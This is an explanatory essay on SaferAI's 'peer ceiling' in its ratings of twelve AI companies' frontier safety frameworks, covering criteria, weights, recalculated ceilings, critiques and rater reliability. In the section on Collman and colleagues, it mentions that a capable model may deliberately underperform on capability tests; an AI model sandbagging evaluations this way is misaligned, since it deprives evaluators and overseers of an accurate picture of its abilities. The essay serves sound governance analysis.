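# The "peer ceiling" in SaferAI's ratings of frontier AI safety frameworks

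## What SaferAI rates and how it scores a framework

SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates AI companies' safety frameworks, the policies that set out how the companies will manage catastrophic risks from their models. With the ratings it publishes a "peer ceiling", the total a company would score if it matched, on every criterion, the highest score achieved by any of the twelve rated companies. In the latest version of the ratings, the ceiling was 54%, the median company scored 18%, and Anthropic, which ranked first, scored 34%. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) presents the ratings and explains the method; its first version put the ceiling at 52%. Stelling, Murray and colleagues take the gap between the median and the ceiling to suggest that a typical company could roughly triple its score by adopting provisions its competitors have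 already published.

### Safety frameworks and their legal role

Companies give their safety frameworks different names. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. The first appeared in September 2023. Sixteen companies promised to publish one when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more have joined since, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. METR counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025, and SaferAI rates these twelve. Six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published one. Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed the commitments or published a framework.

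Most frameworks have an if-then structure. The company names a capability threshold, which is an ability that a model might develop and that would pose a severe risk. Amazon's threshold for weapons, for example, is reached when a model's instruction would let a non-specialist reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The company commits to testing its models for that ability and adding safeguards once a model has it. Some safeguards protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft, and others stop users from drawing out the dangerous capability. METR found deployment safeguards in all twelve frameworks, weight security in eleven, capability thresholds in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. METR records only whether each element is present, illustrating it with quotations, while SaferAI grades how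 well each company has dealt with it.

The Seoul commitments were voluntary, but the European Union and California have since built rules around the frameworks they called for. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and a developer can show compliance by signing and following the Act's Code of Practice. Signatories must supply a framework, and the clauses METR quotes require them to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, its thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. A developer that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.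 The exact wording of a framework therefore matters more than it did in 2024, because a regulator can check compliance much more easily when a company wrote that it "will" do something than when it wrote that it "may".

SaferAI published earlier ratings in October 2024 and July 2025. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that Meta started with half of Google DeepMind's score in the first round and had overtaken it by the second. Some of that reversal may come from a change of method, because the 2024 round drew on everything a company had published, including research and system cards, and SaferAI has since counted only frameworks. Neither Semafor's account of the July ratings nor Stelling and colleagues' description of the 2024 round mentions a combined best-practice score, so the peer ceiling may have been new with their paper.

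### The criteria and the scale

SaferAI took its 65 criteria from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by Siméon Campos and colleagues, which adapts risk management standards from high-risk industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The governance criteria cover practices long established in banking, such as risk committees, risk officers and internal audit. Campos is SaferAI's chief executive, and he wrote the ratings paper with Lily Stelling and two of his co-authors on the framework, Henry Papadatos and Malcolm Murray. SaferAI is therefore in effect grading companies against its own account of good risk management.

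The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth 25% of the total:

- *Risk identification* covers how a company classifies known risks, looks for unknown ones, and models the steps by which a risk could turn into harm.
- *Risk analysis and evaluation* covers the company's risk tolerance, meaning the most risk it says it will accept, and the measurable thresholds it derives from that. Key risk indicators measure danger, usually through a model's performance on capability tests. Key control indicators measure whether safeguards are strong enough, for instance by the share of jailbreak attempts (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) that succeed.
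- *Risk treatment* covers the safeguards themselves, the evidence that they work, and monitoring after release.
- *Risk governance* covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them, who audits the process and what the company tells outsiders.

Each criterion has a checklist of things the raters look for in the framework before placing it on a seven-step scale. They ignore model cards, research papers and internal practice for three reasons. First, a framework is a standing commitment, whereas a research paper may describe an experiment the company has since dropped. Second, companies differ greatly in how much they publish, so counting everything would favour the large ones. Third, model cards vary in depth, even between models from the same company.

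| Score | What it means |
|---|---|
| 0% | The company does not mention the matter at all |
| 10% | A minimal reference, with almost no detail |
| 25% | Partly addressed, with sparse and underdeveloped detail |
| 50% | Moderately addressed, with a structured approach but important gaps |
| 75% | Well addressed in substantial detail, with minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive, robust and mature |
| 100% | Exemplary in every respect |

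The steps are closer together at the ends of the scale because the raters think it takes more precision to distinguish absence from a bare mention than to distinguish two middling efforts. Anthropic earned the only 100% in the table, for committing to re-run its evaluations both at fixed intervals and after set increases in computing power.

A framework's score depends on its wording as well as its content. The raters give less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will", since one purpose of a framework is to settle practices before a risk materialises, while outsiders can still examine them. During the assessment, the raters lowered Google DeepMind's mark for monitoring whether safeguards still work because the company had weakened its wording. In version 2.0 of its framework, it wrote that its safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe)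 "will be updated" through adversarial testing and revised threat models. In version 3.0, from September 2025, it changed this to "may be updated if deemed necessary".

### From criteria to a total

To get a company's total, the raters take weighted averages, first within small groups of criteria, then within each dimension, then across the four dimensions. They set the weights by their own judgment of what matters most for managing risk. Multiplying the published weights across these levels gives 5% of the total for covering the main risks known from the literature and about 0.2% for promising not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators.

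In some places a company can reach the same mark by another route. For security measures, the ordinary score gives 60% of the weight to how precisely the company defines its measures and 40% to its proof that they suffice. A third criterion asks whether outside experts verify the measures, and the raters use that score instead if it is higher:

score = max(0.6 × definition + 0.4 × proof, third-party verification)

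The same rule applies to safeguards against misuse. It is meant to give a company with thin internal evidence full credit if independent experts do the checking. The rule has made no difference so far, because no company in the published table scores higher for third-party verification than it does by the ordinary route on either kind of measure. G42, an AI company based in the United Arab Emirates, came closest, scoring 25% for third-party verification of its misuse safeguards and 30% by the ordinary route.

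Criterion 2.1.1.1, for example, asks whether a company has defined its risk tolerance at least qualitatively. The checklist requires a clear and explicit tolerance for each domain of risk, which can be expressed as a described scenario. Ideally, a company would state a probability and a severity. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a less than 1% chance of more than $500 million in economic damage per year.

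Meta scores highest, at 75%. It lists six catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, three in cybersecurity and three in chemical and biological weapons. One of them is widespread economic damage through fraud and scams at scale. The raters accept this list as an implicit risk tolerance, but they fault Meta for leaving "widespread" undefined and for not expressing the tolerance in terms of probability and severity.

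xAI gets 50%. For misuse it gives actual numbers, more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, but it sets no tolerance for loss of control. Google DeepMind gets 10%. It says that its capability thresholds correspond to a "heightened risk of severe harm" and defines neither "heightened" nor "severe", and it expressly declines to set acceptance criteria for the risk of misaligned models, on the ground that those thresholds are still exploratory.

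xAI ranks below Meta on this criterion, even though xAI's tolerance includes a death toll and a dollar figure and Meta gives neither. The reason appears to be coverage. By METR's summary, xAI's framework deals with malicious use and loss of control, but xAI sets a tolerance only for malicious use. Meta's framework deals only with cybersecurity and with chemical and biological risks, and Meta names outcomes for both. Meta loses no points on this criterion for leaving out loss of control. It does lose points on the separate criterion about covering the risks known from the literature, where it gets 25% and xAI gets 50%.

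The qualitative tolerance makes up 33% of a group that counts for 80% of a larger group. That larger group counts for 35% of a dimension, and the dimension counts for 25% of the total. The tolerance's share of the total is therefore 0.33 × 0.80 × 0.35 × 0.25, or about 2.3%. Meta's score of 75% on it adds 1.7 points to the company's total, and Google DeepMind's 10% adds about 0.2. The difference of 1.5 points is larger than the one-point gap between the two companies' totals.

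### The totals

| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
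| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

Eight of the twelve companies score 20% or less, and none reaches 50% in any dimension. A company's scores can also differ widely between dimensions. xAI matches Google DeepMind on risk identification but scores 5% on risk treatment, the lowest of the twelve, while Microsoft scores 7% on risk identification and 28% on risk treatment. G42 ranks third, but Stelling and colleagues caution that SaferAI helped write its framework.

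Anthropic's 34% also applies to version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. In February 2026, after the assessment had closed, Anthropic replaced it with version 3, which dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally.

The totals are low partly by design. Stelling and colleagues describe their criteria as an "aspirational benchmark", which doesn't reflect what AI companies do now and may not reflect what they could achieve. They chose it because regulators, investors and civil society may expect a safety framework to give the same assurance as risk management does in nuclear power or aviation, and a benchmark drawn from those industries shows how far short the frameworks fall. They acknowledge that those industries had decades to develop their practices. All twelve companies score 0% on three of the criteria: a risk tolerance stated fully in numbers, a justification for accepting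 more risk than other industries do, and a promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. A total of 18% therefore shows how far a framework is from a standard that perhaps no company could meet today, but not how much of that gap the company could close now. The peer ceiling is a closer standard because it consists only of scores that some company has already earned.

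## Whether the ceiling shows that companies could do better

Stelling and colleagues use the ceiling mainly as evidence about feasibility. Once one company has committed to a measure, they reason, others find it harder to claim that the measure is impractical or premature. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. If a company has written a commitment into its framework, the commitment is feasible.
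2. What is feasible for that company is feasible for the others.
3. One company could hold all the best provisions at once.
4. Low scores therefore reflect companies' choices more than any constraint on them.

Stelling and colleagues write cautiously that low scores "could reflect adoption choices", and they admit that companies may not act on their commitments and that practices may not transfer. No critic outside SaferAI appears to have published an objection to the peer ceiling itself, so objections have to come from SaferAI's own paper, wider writing on safety frameworks, and the scores.

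### Writing a commitment and keeping it

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes grading frameworks from A to F. Its tests of whether a commitment is feasible include whether other actors have "successfully done what the framework requires". SaferAI's scores show only that other companies have promised to do so.

xAI is the example Stelling and colleagues give of the difference. It committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. xAI's draft framework had also contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and the final framework, published that August, left the thresholds out.

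Excluding xAI because of this example would leave the ceiling unchanged, since xAI never holds the highest score alone on any of the 65 criteria. The general objection remains, but it is stronger for some criteria than others. Some criteria only require a company to write something down, such as its risk tolerance or governance structure, so one example proves that others could do the same. But when a company says it will stress-test its safeguards, the text proves only that it was willing to make the promise in public. Stelling and colleagues reply that fines under California's SB 53 may bring companies' practices closer to what they write. They concede that without independent audits, outsiders can't tell a company with good practices and thin documentation from one with poor practices and thorough documentation.

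### Promises from companies with weaker models

A company far behind the frontier may never have to carry out its most demanding commitments, so it can easily write ambitious ones. Stelling and colleagues raise this possibility. They count 16 criteria on which a company outside the "frontier five" scored highest. The frontier five is their name for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta, which they chose for leading in model capability. They don't say how much of the ceiling depends on those 16 criteria.

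The published scores and weights are enough to calculate the ceiling. The table gives it for all twelve companies and then for the frontier five alone.

| Dimension | Ceiling, all twelve | Ceiling, frontier five | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 46.6% | 43.2% | 3.4 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39.4% | 38.9% | 0.5 |
| Risk treatment | 57.1% | 50.7% | 6.4 |
| Risk governance | 75.4% | 61.5% | 13.9 |
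| Total | 54.6% | 48.6% | 6.1 |

The total for all twelve is slightly above the published 54% because SaferAI's subtotal for risk treatment is lower than the individual scores imply.

Leaving out the other seven companies lowers the ceiling by about six points, to 48.6%. That is still more than twice the frontier five's median of 21%, and well above Anthropic's 34%. So even if every promise from outside the frontier five were worthless, those five would still have a lot to copy from each other.

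More than half of the six points come from governance, which contains eight of the 16 criteria. Amazon's security measures account for about 1.5 points, and G42's management risk committee for about 1.0. Amazon is probably describing things it already does rather than making easy promises, since it spends nearly three pages on its security infrastructure and names encryption standards and a key-management service that its cloud business sells. It is easier to suspect that G42's committee is only a promise, and SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

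The recalculation doesn't correct for the easy commitments that the leading companies themselves can make about capabilities their models have not reached. Their frameworks are also vaguer about those capabilities. OpenAI describes in detail the security it requires for models of "High" capability, but not for the next level up, "Critical". Anthropic's version 2.2 likewise gives detailed measures for its baseline safety level and only general outcomes for the level above. SaferAI's raters took marks off for this, and both companies score 40% on security measures, so the ceiling already accounts for some of the problem.

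### What transfers and what combines

The ceiling is highest for governance provisions, so they are a good test of whether companies can copy each other. G42 scores 90% for its risk committee, which consists of the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the Head of Responsible AI, the Head of Technology Risk and the General Counsel. Meta scores 25% on this criterion, Amazon 10% and the other nine companies 0%. The committee doesn't seem to depend on G42's size, ownership or products. Any of the other companies could appoint four executives and publish their names, though such a committee would do little good without the power to delay a release.

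For oversight by the board of directors, OpenAI and Naver both score 90%. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse management's decisions. At Naver, a South Korean internet company, the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision. Because the two companies are very different, their similar board powers are better evidence that other companies could do the same than one example would be. Google DeepMind would find this harder to copy because the relevant board belongs to its parent company, Alphabet.

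Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would be even harder to copy, because another company would have to found a new institution and give it access to confidential information. The Trust is a body outside the board. Anthropic consults it on changes to its policy and sends it reports on capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic scores 75% on this criterion, Google DeepMind scores 10% for a vague reference to governance bodies, and the other ten companies score zero. But the criterion is worth only 2.5% of the total, so the Trust adds 1.9 points to the ceiling. Even if no other company could reproduce it, subtracting those points would leave a ceiling of about 52%.

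Companies also worry about different risks, which can make it harder for one to adopt another's practices. METR notes that NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise risks specific to particular domains, rather than catastrophic risk alone. Cohere has the top score, 75%, for prioritising severe and probable risks, because it rates the likelihood and severity of different harms from low to very high. It declines to cover autonomous AI because it considers research on the subject still immature. A method for ranking familiar harms may not help a company rank catastrophes that have never happened. Stelling and colleagues also note that Cohere doesn't apply its ratings to risk models. This criterion is worth only 0.6% of the total score, so it barely affects the ceiling.

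Resources matter too. Alaga and colleagues would judge feasibility partly by a company's in-house competence and by the time, money and staff it sets aside. What other companies have done is little evidence of either. Anthropic says risk governance should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable". It evidently hopes others will adopt its practices, but "proportional" leaves room for a small developer to do less.

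Combining provisions raises a separate problem, since no company has both a strong board committee and a strong outside body. OpenAI scores 90% for the committee and 0% for the outside body, while Anthropic scores 25% and 75%. The highest oversight score for any single company is therefore 50%, compared with 82.5% for the ceiling. The two provisions do look compatible. Anthropic only consults its Trust, so a company with a board committee could add a similar outside body without creating a second veto.

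Roles below the board would overlap more. A company at the ceiling would have Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves deployments, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, and G42's risk committee. Someone would have to decide which of them prevails. Banks run several such functions side by side, so the arrangement is plausible, but SaferAI's calculation doesn't account for whether the highest-scoring provisions fit together or for the cost of running them all.

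A more modest combination avoids most of these doubts. If Anthropic and OpenAI each adopted whatever the other does better, and ignored the remaining ten companies, each would score about 43% by the same calculation. That is nine points above Anthropic's current score, and almost half the distance from that score to the full ceiling.

### Choice or constraint

Whether a low score reflects a company's choice depends on what the company would have to do to raise it. Stelling and colleagues see an adoption problem in governance, where the ceiling is 75% and the median 20%, because most AI companies haven't taken up practices that banking, nuclear power and aviation worked out long ago. They suspect an innovation problem in risk analysis, where the ceiling is only 39%. There may not yet be good methods for measuring the risk from a frontier model, in which case companies have little to copy.

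The distinction is useful, but it doesn't follow the boundaries of the dimensions. Risk treatment contains both problems. The ceiling is 74% for security measures, which companies can borrow from ordinary cybersecurity, and 40% for safeguards against misuse. Parts of risk analysis need no new science either. Only Google DeepMind gets any credit for seeking outside guidance on how much risk to accept, and its score is just 10%. A company could hold a public consultation on that question now. It could also publish a numerical risk tolerance, though perhaps nobody knows how to prove that a given model stays below it.

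Microsoft and Amazon score 25% and 21% on governance, against 49% for Anthropic and 35% for OpenAI. This is surprising if good AI governance only requires carrying over ordinary corporate practice. Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI governance may need practices that ordinary corporate governance lacks, that large companies may not have bothered to write their existing practices into their frameworks, and that companies with less capable models may feel less pressure to document much. If the large companies have left out existing practices, part of the gap is in documentation, and they could raise their scores by writing down what they already do.

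Competition also limits companies. A company may be able to adopt a commitment and still believe that being the only one to do so would put it at too great a disadvantage. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from a research centre on AI governance, lists six companies whose frameworks indicate that they consider their models' risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Meta, for instance, promises to stop development only where its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If one company lowers its standards, the baseline for the others drops as well.

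Anthropic gave this as its main reason for replacing its policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe depends on every frontier developer. It said that if it slowed down to put safeguards in place while others did not, less responsible companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has a section of recommendations for the whole industry, separate from its own roadmap, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

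Anthropic published its first policy in 2023 and, less than two and a half years later, decided that it should not be bound to pause alone. This is the most serious counterexample to the inference that a commitment is feasible because one company wrote it. However, a commitment to pause puts a company at an unusually large disadvantage to its competitors, and appointing a risk officer or protecting whistleblowers has no comparable effect. SaferAI's argument is therefore most convincing for governance, which also has the widest gap between the median and the ceiling.

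### Feasible and adequate

Companies could write frameworks that score above the ceiling. The ceiling is still 0% on three criteria, and it covers only the frameworks SaferAI rated, so it leaves out commitments that companies made earlier and then withdrew. The highest current score for looking for unknown risks is 10%, but OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, promised a dedicated workstream for identifying new categories of risk and acknowledged that its list was almost certainly incomplete. Anthropic once promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and later deleted the passage.

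Reaching the ceiling also wouldn't show that a company is safe. Stelling and colleagues say that closing the gap could make AI substantially safer if better frameworks reduce risk, but they don't test that assumption. Their criteria measure whether a company describes a process, which doesn't show whether the process works. A company could score well for defining capability thresholds that are too high to detect any danger, or for hiring auditors who lack expertise or independence. Alaga and colleagues make the same distinction when they define a framework's credibility as the likelihood that it would keep risks acceptable if followed. They say this isn't necessarily linked to best practice. The ideal framework might, for example, forbid training any frontier model until someone can formally verify that it is safe.

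Collman, Rogero and Brewer go much further in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They wrote it for a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and reviewed 2023–2025 frameworks from the same five frontier companies. They compare the companies' task to crossing a minefield. They say most frameworks include ways to avoid the mines the companies can detect, some include efforts to get better at detecting mines, and hardly any allow for mines that nobody can detect yet.

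Much of their case concerns testing. A capability test can show that a model can do something, but not that it can't, because users may later find better ways to draw the ability out and a capable model may deliberately underperform. Collman and colleagues say the companies still treat a negative result as permission to continue, and don't estimate how often their tests miss something. They also argue that covering 99% of possible attacks may not help against an adversary who can search for the remaining 1%. They want each company to publish the total risk it believes it is creating, the reliability of its safeguards and the risk it will accept, even if the numbers are guesses. They expect honest numbers to show that development should stop.

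Their demands concern the criteria with the lowest ceilings. SaferAI's two criteria on expressing risk tolerance in numbers have ceilings of 10% and 0%, and its criteria on unknown risks have a ceiling of 10%. Together, these criteria make up just under 10% of the total weight, so a company could ignore them all and still score 90%.

The disagreement is therefore partly about arithmetic. In SaferAI's weighted average, good governance makes up for a missing risk estimate. If safety depends on the weakest part of a framework, an average is misleading. Alaga and colleagues recognised the problem in their own scheme and advised against a single overall grade. For anyone who wanted one, they suggested multiplying three categories, which are how well the framework would work, whether the company will follow it, and whether outsiders can check:

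overall grade = (w₁ × effectiveness) × (w₂ × adherence) × (w₃ × assurance)

Here each w is a weight, and a score of zero in one category makes the whole product zero.

Someone who accepts all of Collman and colleagues' criticisms can still agree that most companies could improve their scores by copying others, but can't treat 54% as a safe level. Other graders are also unimpressed by the best existing frameworks. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* graded the safety frameworks of nine companies. The highest grade was Anthropic's B-, while OpenAI got a C+ and xAI a D.

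### The case for flexible commitments

Collman and colleagues think the frameworks bind companies too loosely, but Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's new policy, thinks the old one was too rigid. He defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky thinks specific commitments were a mistake and aspirational goals would work better.

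Part of the case is about Anthropic's incentives. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a capability threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. GovAI reports the argument that this gave Anthropic a reason not to make such a declaration, and so could give a misleading picture of the risk. If that is right, some of the firm wording that SaferAI rewards could make a company's risk assessments less honest.

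The new policy drew objections on grounds of trust. A commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled Anthropic employees saying that the old policy was an explicit commitment and that outsiders should hold the company to it. Another pointed out that Karnofsky had written a report called *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. And if, as the incentive argument suggests, a company can't be trusted to report a threshold honestly when the consequences are expensive, outsiders have even more reason to want someone else to do the measuring.

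The argument also applies to only part of the ceiling. It is strongest against the criteria on capability thresholds, required safeguards and pauses, which contribute about eight of the ceiling's 54 points. It gives a company no obvious reason to go without a risk officer, an internal audit or whistleblower protections.

Stelling and colleagues write that discretionary wording may be appropriate if a framework exists to help a company learn how to manage new risks. It becomes a problem when regulators and the public rely on the framework to hold the company to account. They also accept that outside auditors can provide accountability without the firm public promises that some of their criteria reward. Anthropic (2026) says its new policy includes measures to make its decisions more transparent and accountable, and the policy provides for risk reports and external review. But in the frameworks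 SaferAI rated, no company scored above 25% for having outsiders verify that its safeguards are sufficient, so companies that want flexibility have very little to copy from each other on this point.

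## How reliable the scores behind the ceiling are

### Who gave the scores

One SaferAI researcher gave 540 of the 780 initial scores, covering risk identification, risk analysis and risk treatment, and another gave the 240 for governance. Two more researchers then reviewed all the scores to check that the raters had treated the companies alike and had sound reasons. Stelling and colleagues say the team "iterated until disagreements were minimal", but they report no statistic for how often or by how much the raters disagreed. The reviewers apparently worked from the initial scores instead of grading the frameworks blind, so there is probably no independent second set of scores to compare.

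The division of labour matters because a different researcher scored governance, which has by far the highest ceiling. Scores of 75% or more make up 15% of the governance scores but only 4% of the rest. Governance practices may be more mature, as Stelling and colleagues believe, or that researcher may have been more willing to give high marks. The median governance score is 20%, close to the 21% for risk treatment, which doesn't suggest general leniency. But the reviewers checked for consistency between companies, and that check wouldn't show whether 75% in governance means the same as 75% in risk analysis.

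Older scores allow a rough test of consistency. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) and *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) give July 2025 scores for five companies. Their numbering and weights match SaferAI's, so the scores apparently come from an earlier SaferAI round. Stelling and colleagues don't list Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta among the companies that changed their frameworks during the analysis. For those three, the sheets and the later ratings share five criteria on known risks and risk tolerance, which gives 15 pairs of scores, nine of which match.

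Five of the six scores differ by one step on the scale. The sixth, OpenAI's score for explaining why it leaves some risks out, rose from 10% to 50%. SaferAI had tightened some of its wording. In July, for example, it asked for a risk tolerance covering "most" risks, and it now asks for one covering all risks. That may be why Meta's score on that criterion fell from 90% to 75%, but stricter wording can't explain the five scores that rose. OpenAI's 50% is the highest score on its criterion, so the ceiling would be just over a point lower if that score had stayed at 10%.

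Some scores within the current round are also inconsistent. On one of the quantitative risk tolerance criteria, OpenAI gets 10% for defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI also gives a death toll and a dollar figure, but gets 0%.

Anyone can find such discrepancies because SaferAI publishes more than 100,000 words explaining all 780 scores, with quotations from the frameworks. A critic who thinks a score is too high can look up the passage behind it and recalculate the ceiling. This safeguard works only if someone does the checking.

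### How the highest score magnifies generous errors

Suppose all twelve frameworks deserve 50% on some criterion, and the raters score each one a step too high 10% of the time and a step too low 10% of the time, with independent errors. The chance that at least one company gets 75% is then 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%, and that one score would raise the ceiling to 75% even though no company deserves more than 50%. The median would hardly ever move, because at least six of the twelve scores would have to be wrong in the same direction.

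The same holds whenever individual scores are right on average. If X₁ to X₁₂ are the twelve scores and E stands for the expected value, then

E[max(X₁, …, X₁₂)] ≥ max(E[X₁], …, E[X₁₂])

The bias is largest when several companies have similar scores at the top, and small when one is far ahead. For example, G42 scores 90% for its risk committee, against 25% for Meta, so scoring G42 too harshly would lower the ceiling about as much as scoring it too generously would raise it.

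On 35 of the 65 criteria, no two companies share the top score, so the ceiling depends on a single framework's score. Using the second-highest score on every criterion would reduce that dependence. If companies tie for first place, the second-highest score is the same as the top score.

| Dimension | Ceiling from highest scores | Ceiling from second-highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 46.6% | 37.4% |
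| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39.4% | 28.8% |
| Risk treatment | 57.1% | 43.5% |
| Risk governance | 75.4% | 52.0% |
| Total | 54.6% | 40.4% |

This overcorrects, because it excludes companies that really do lead along with those that were scored generously. The total is still above Anthropic's 34% and more than twice the median of 18%. Scoring error could mean that the ceiling is closer to double the median than triple, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

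Some of the top scores do look generous. On four criteria, Stelling and colleagues write that no company does what the criterion asks, yet the best score is 50%. These criteria ask for:

- proof that security measures are sufficient (Amazon)
- evidence that protections against loss of control work (OpenAI)
- a demonstration that thresholds keep risk within the company's tolerance (Google DeepMind)
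- a central risk function (NVIDIA)

Amazon, for example, gets its 50% for using formal methods to verify some of its security measures. The scale allows partial credit, so these scores are defensible, but a stricter rater could have given 10%. Cutting these four companies' scores to 10% would lower the ceiling by about 2.1 points, since another company's 25% would become the top score on three of the criteria.

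### Having a process and having a good one

Even a perfectly consistent rater would measure only whether a framework describes the required processes. Judging the quality of those processes would require internal documents and data on how well safeguards work, which outsiders don't have.

OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement shows the difficulty. The raters single it out because it is one of the few with numbers. A model crosses it by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. An outsider could in principle check whether this had happened, but because the pace must last for months, the threshold can't give warning before the acceleration begins.

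G42 has the top score for external audits, at 90%. It promises annual audits of whether it complies with its framework and says it will ask outside experts for advice on capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic gets 75% for roughly annual reviews that it limits to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An auditor could confirm that either company followed its framework without learning whether the safeguards work.

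The raters do sometimes consider quality. They criticize Meta because its process for adding newly discovered risks starts only when a model can carry out a threat scenario from end to end, which they say could miss harmful capabilities at a lower level. Meta still gets 75% on that criterion, the highest score of the twelve.

### The choice of weights

Another group could reasonably weight the criteria differently, but the ceiling depends very little on the weights. The unweighted average of the top scores on all 65 criteria is also 54.6%. The match is partly luck, since low-scoring and high-scoring criteria balance out, but it means the overall figure doesn't come from a convenient set of weights.

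Changing the weights of the four dimensions affects the scores more. If governance counted for 40% of the total and the others for 20% each, the ceiling would be 58.8% and the median about 18.6%. If governance counted for 10% and the others for 30% each, the ceiling would be 50.5% and the median about 17%. The ceiling is roughly three times the median either way, but OpenAI overtakes Anthropic in the ranking when governance counts for 10%.

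### The G42 connection

SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so it may have graded it too generously, even if unintentionally. It may also have steered the company towards provisions that SaferAI's own criteria reward, in which case the scores could be accurate by those criteria and still make G42 look better than it is.

G42 alone holds the top score on three criteria: the risk committee, which adds about 1.0 point to the ceiling, external audits, which add about 0.4, and the security levels it ties to model capabilities, which add about 0.1. Without G42, the ceiling falls by about 1.5 points to 53.1%, and the governance ceiling from 75.4% to 69.9%. The median of the other eleven companies is still 18%. The conflict of interest casts more doubt on G42's third place than on the ceiling.

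### How other graders compare

SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's scorecard of AI companies' efforts to avert catastrophic risks, gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each grader counts. Their own assessment covers only commitments in the framework. Other graders also count safety research and model cards. Meta's framework is more explicit about how risks could arise and about monitoring after release, and Google DeepMind often writes "may".

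The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which graded eight companies on a much wider range of practices, also disagrees with SaferAI by putting Google DeepMind ahead of Meta. The next edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), gives Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D+ overall, but a C and a C- for safety frameworks alone. Most of the gap disappears when the comparison covers only the kind of document SaferAI grades, which supports the explanation that the disagreement comes from the difference in scope. On frameworks, the index also ranks the frontier five in the same order as SaferAI, except that Google DeepMind and Meta change places.

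This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. However, the grades came from the institute's own panel, whose reviewers chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades, which should reduce individual error, but it keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how far the reviewers disagreed.

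Percentages from different graders aren't comparable. A rapid review from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence gave Amazon 58% for an earlier safety policy, measured against practices the UK government had recommended. SaferAI gives the company 18%. Both graders praise Amazon's security, though the Leverhulme review marked the company down for not committing to third-party audits. The graders noticed some of the same strengths but set very different standards, so the ceiling of 54% has meaning only on SaferAI's scale.

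GovAI's *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* proposes seven criteria and 21 indicators but doesn't grade any company. It suggests applying them through surveys, Delphi studies (in which experts grade separately, see one another's answers and then revise their own) or audits. A survey or Delphi study would show how much graders disagree, which SaferAI's process doesn't measure. An auditor with access to a company's records could judge whether the company's processes are any good.

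### What happens when frameworks change

The ceiling falls when a company weakens a provision on which it had the top score, unless another company has the same score. xAI and Google DeepMind both weakened their frameworks in 2025, and Stelling and colleagues list nine criteria on which one of them lost marks as a result. Other companies now match or exceed them on all nine.

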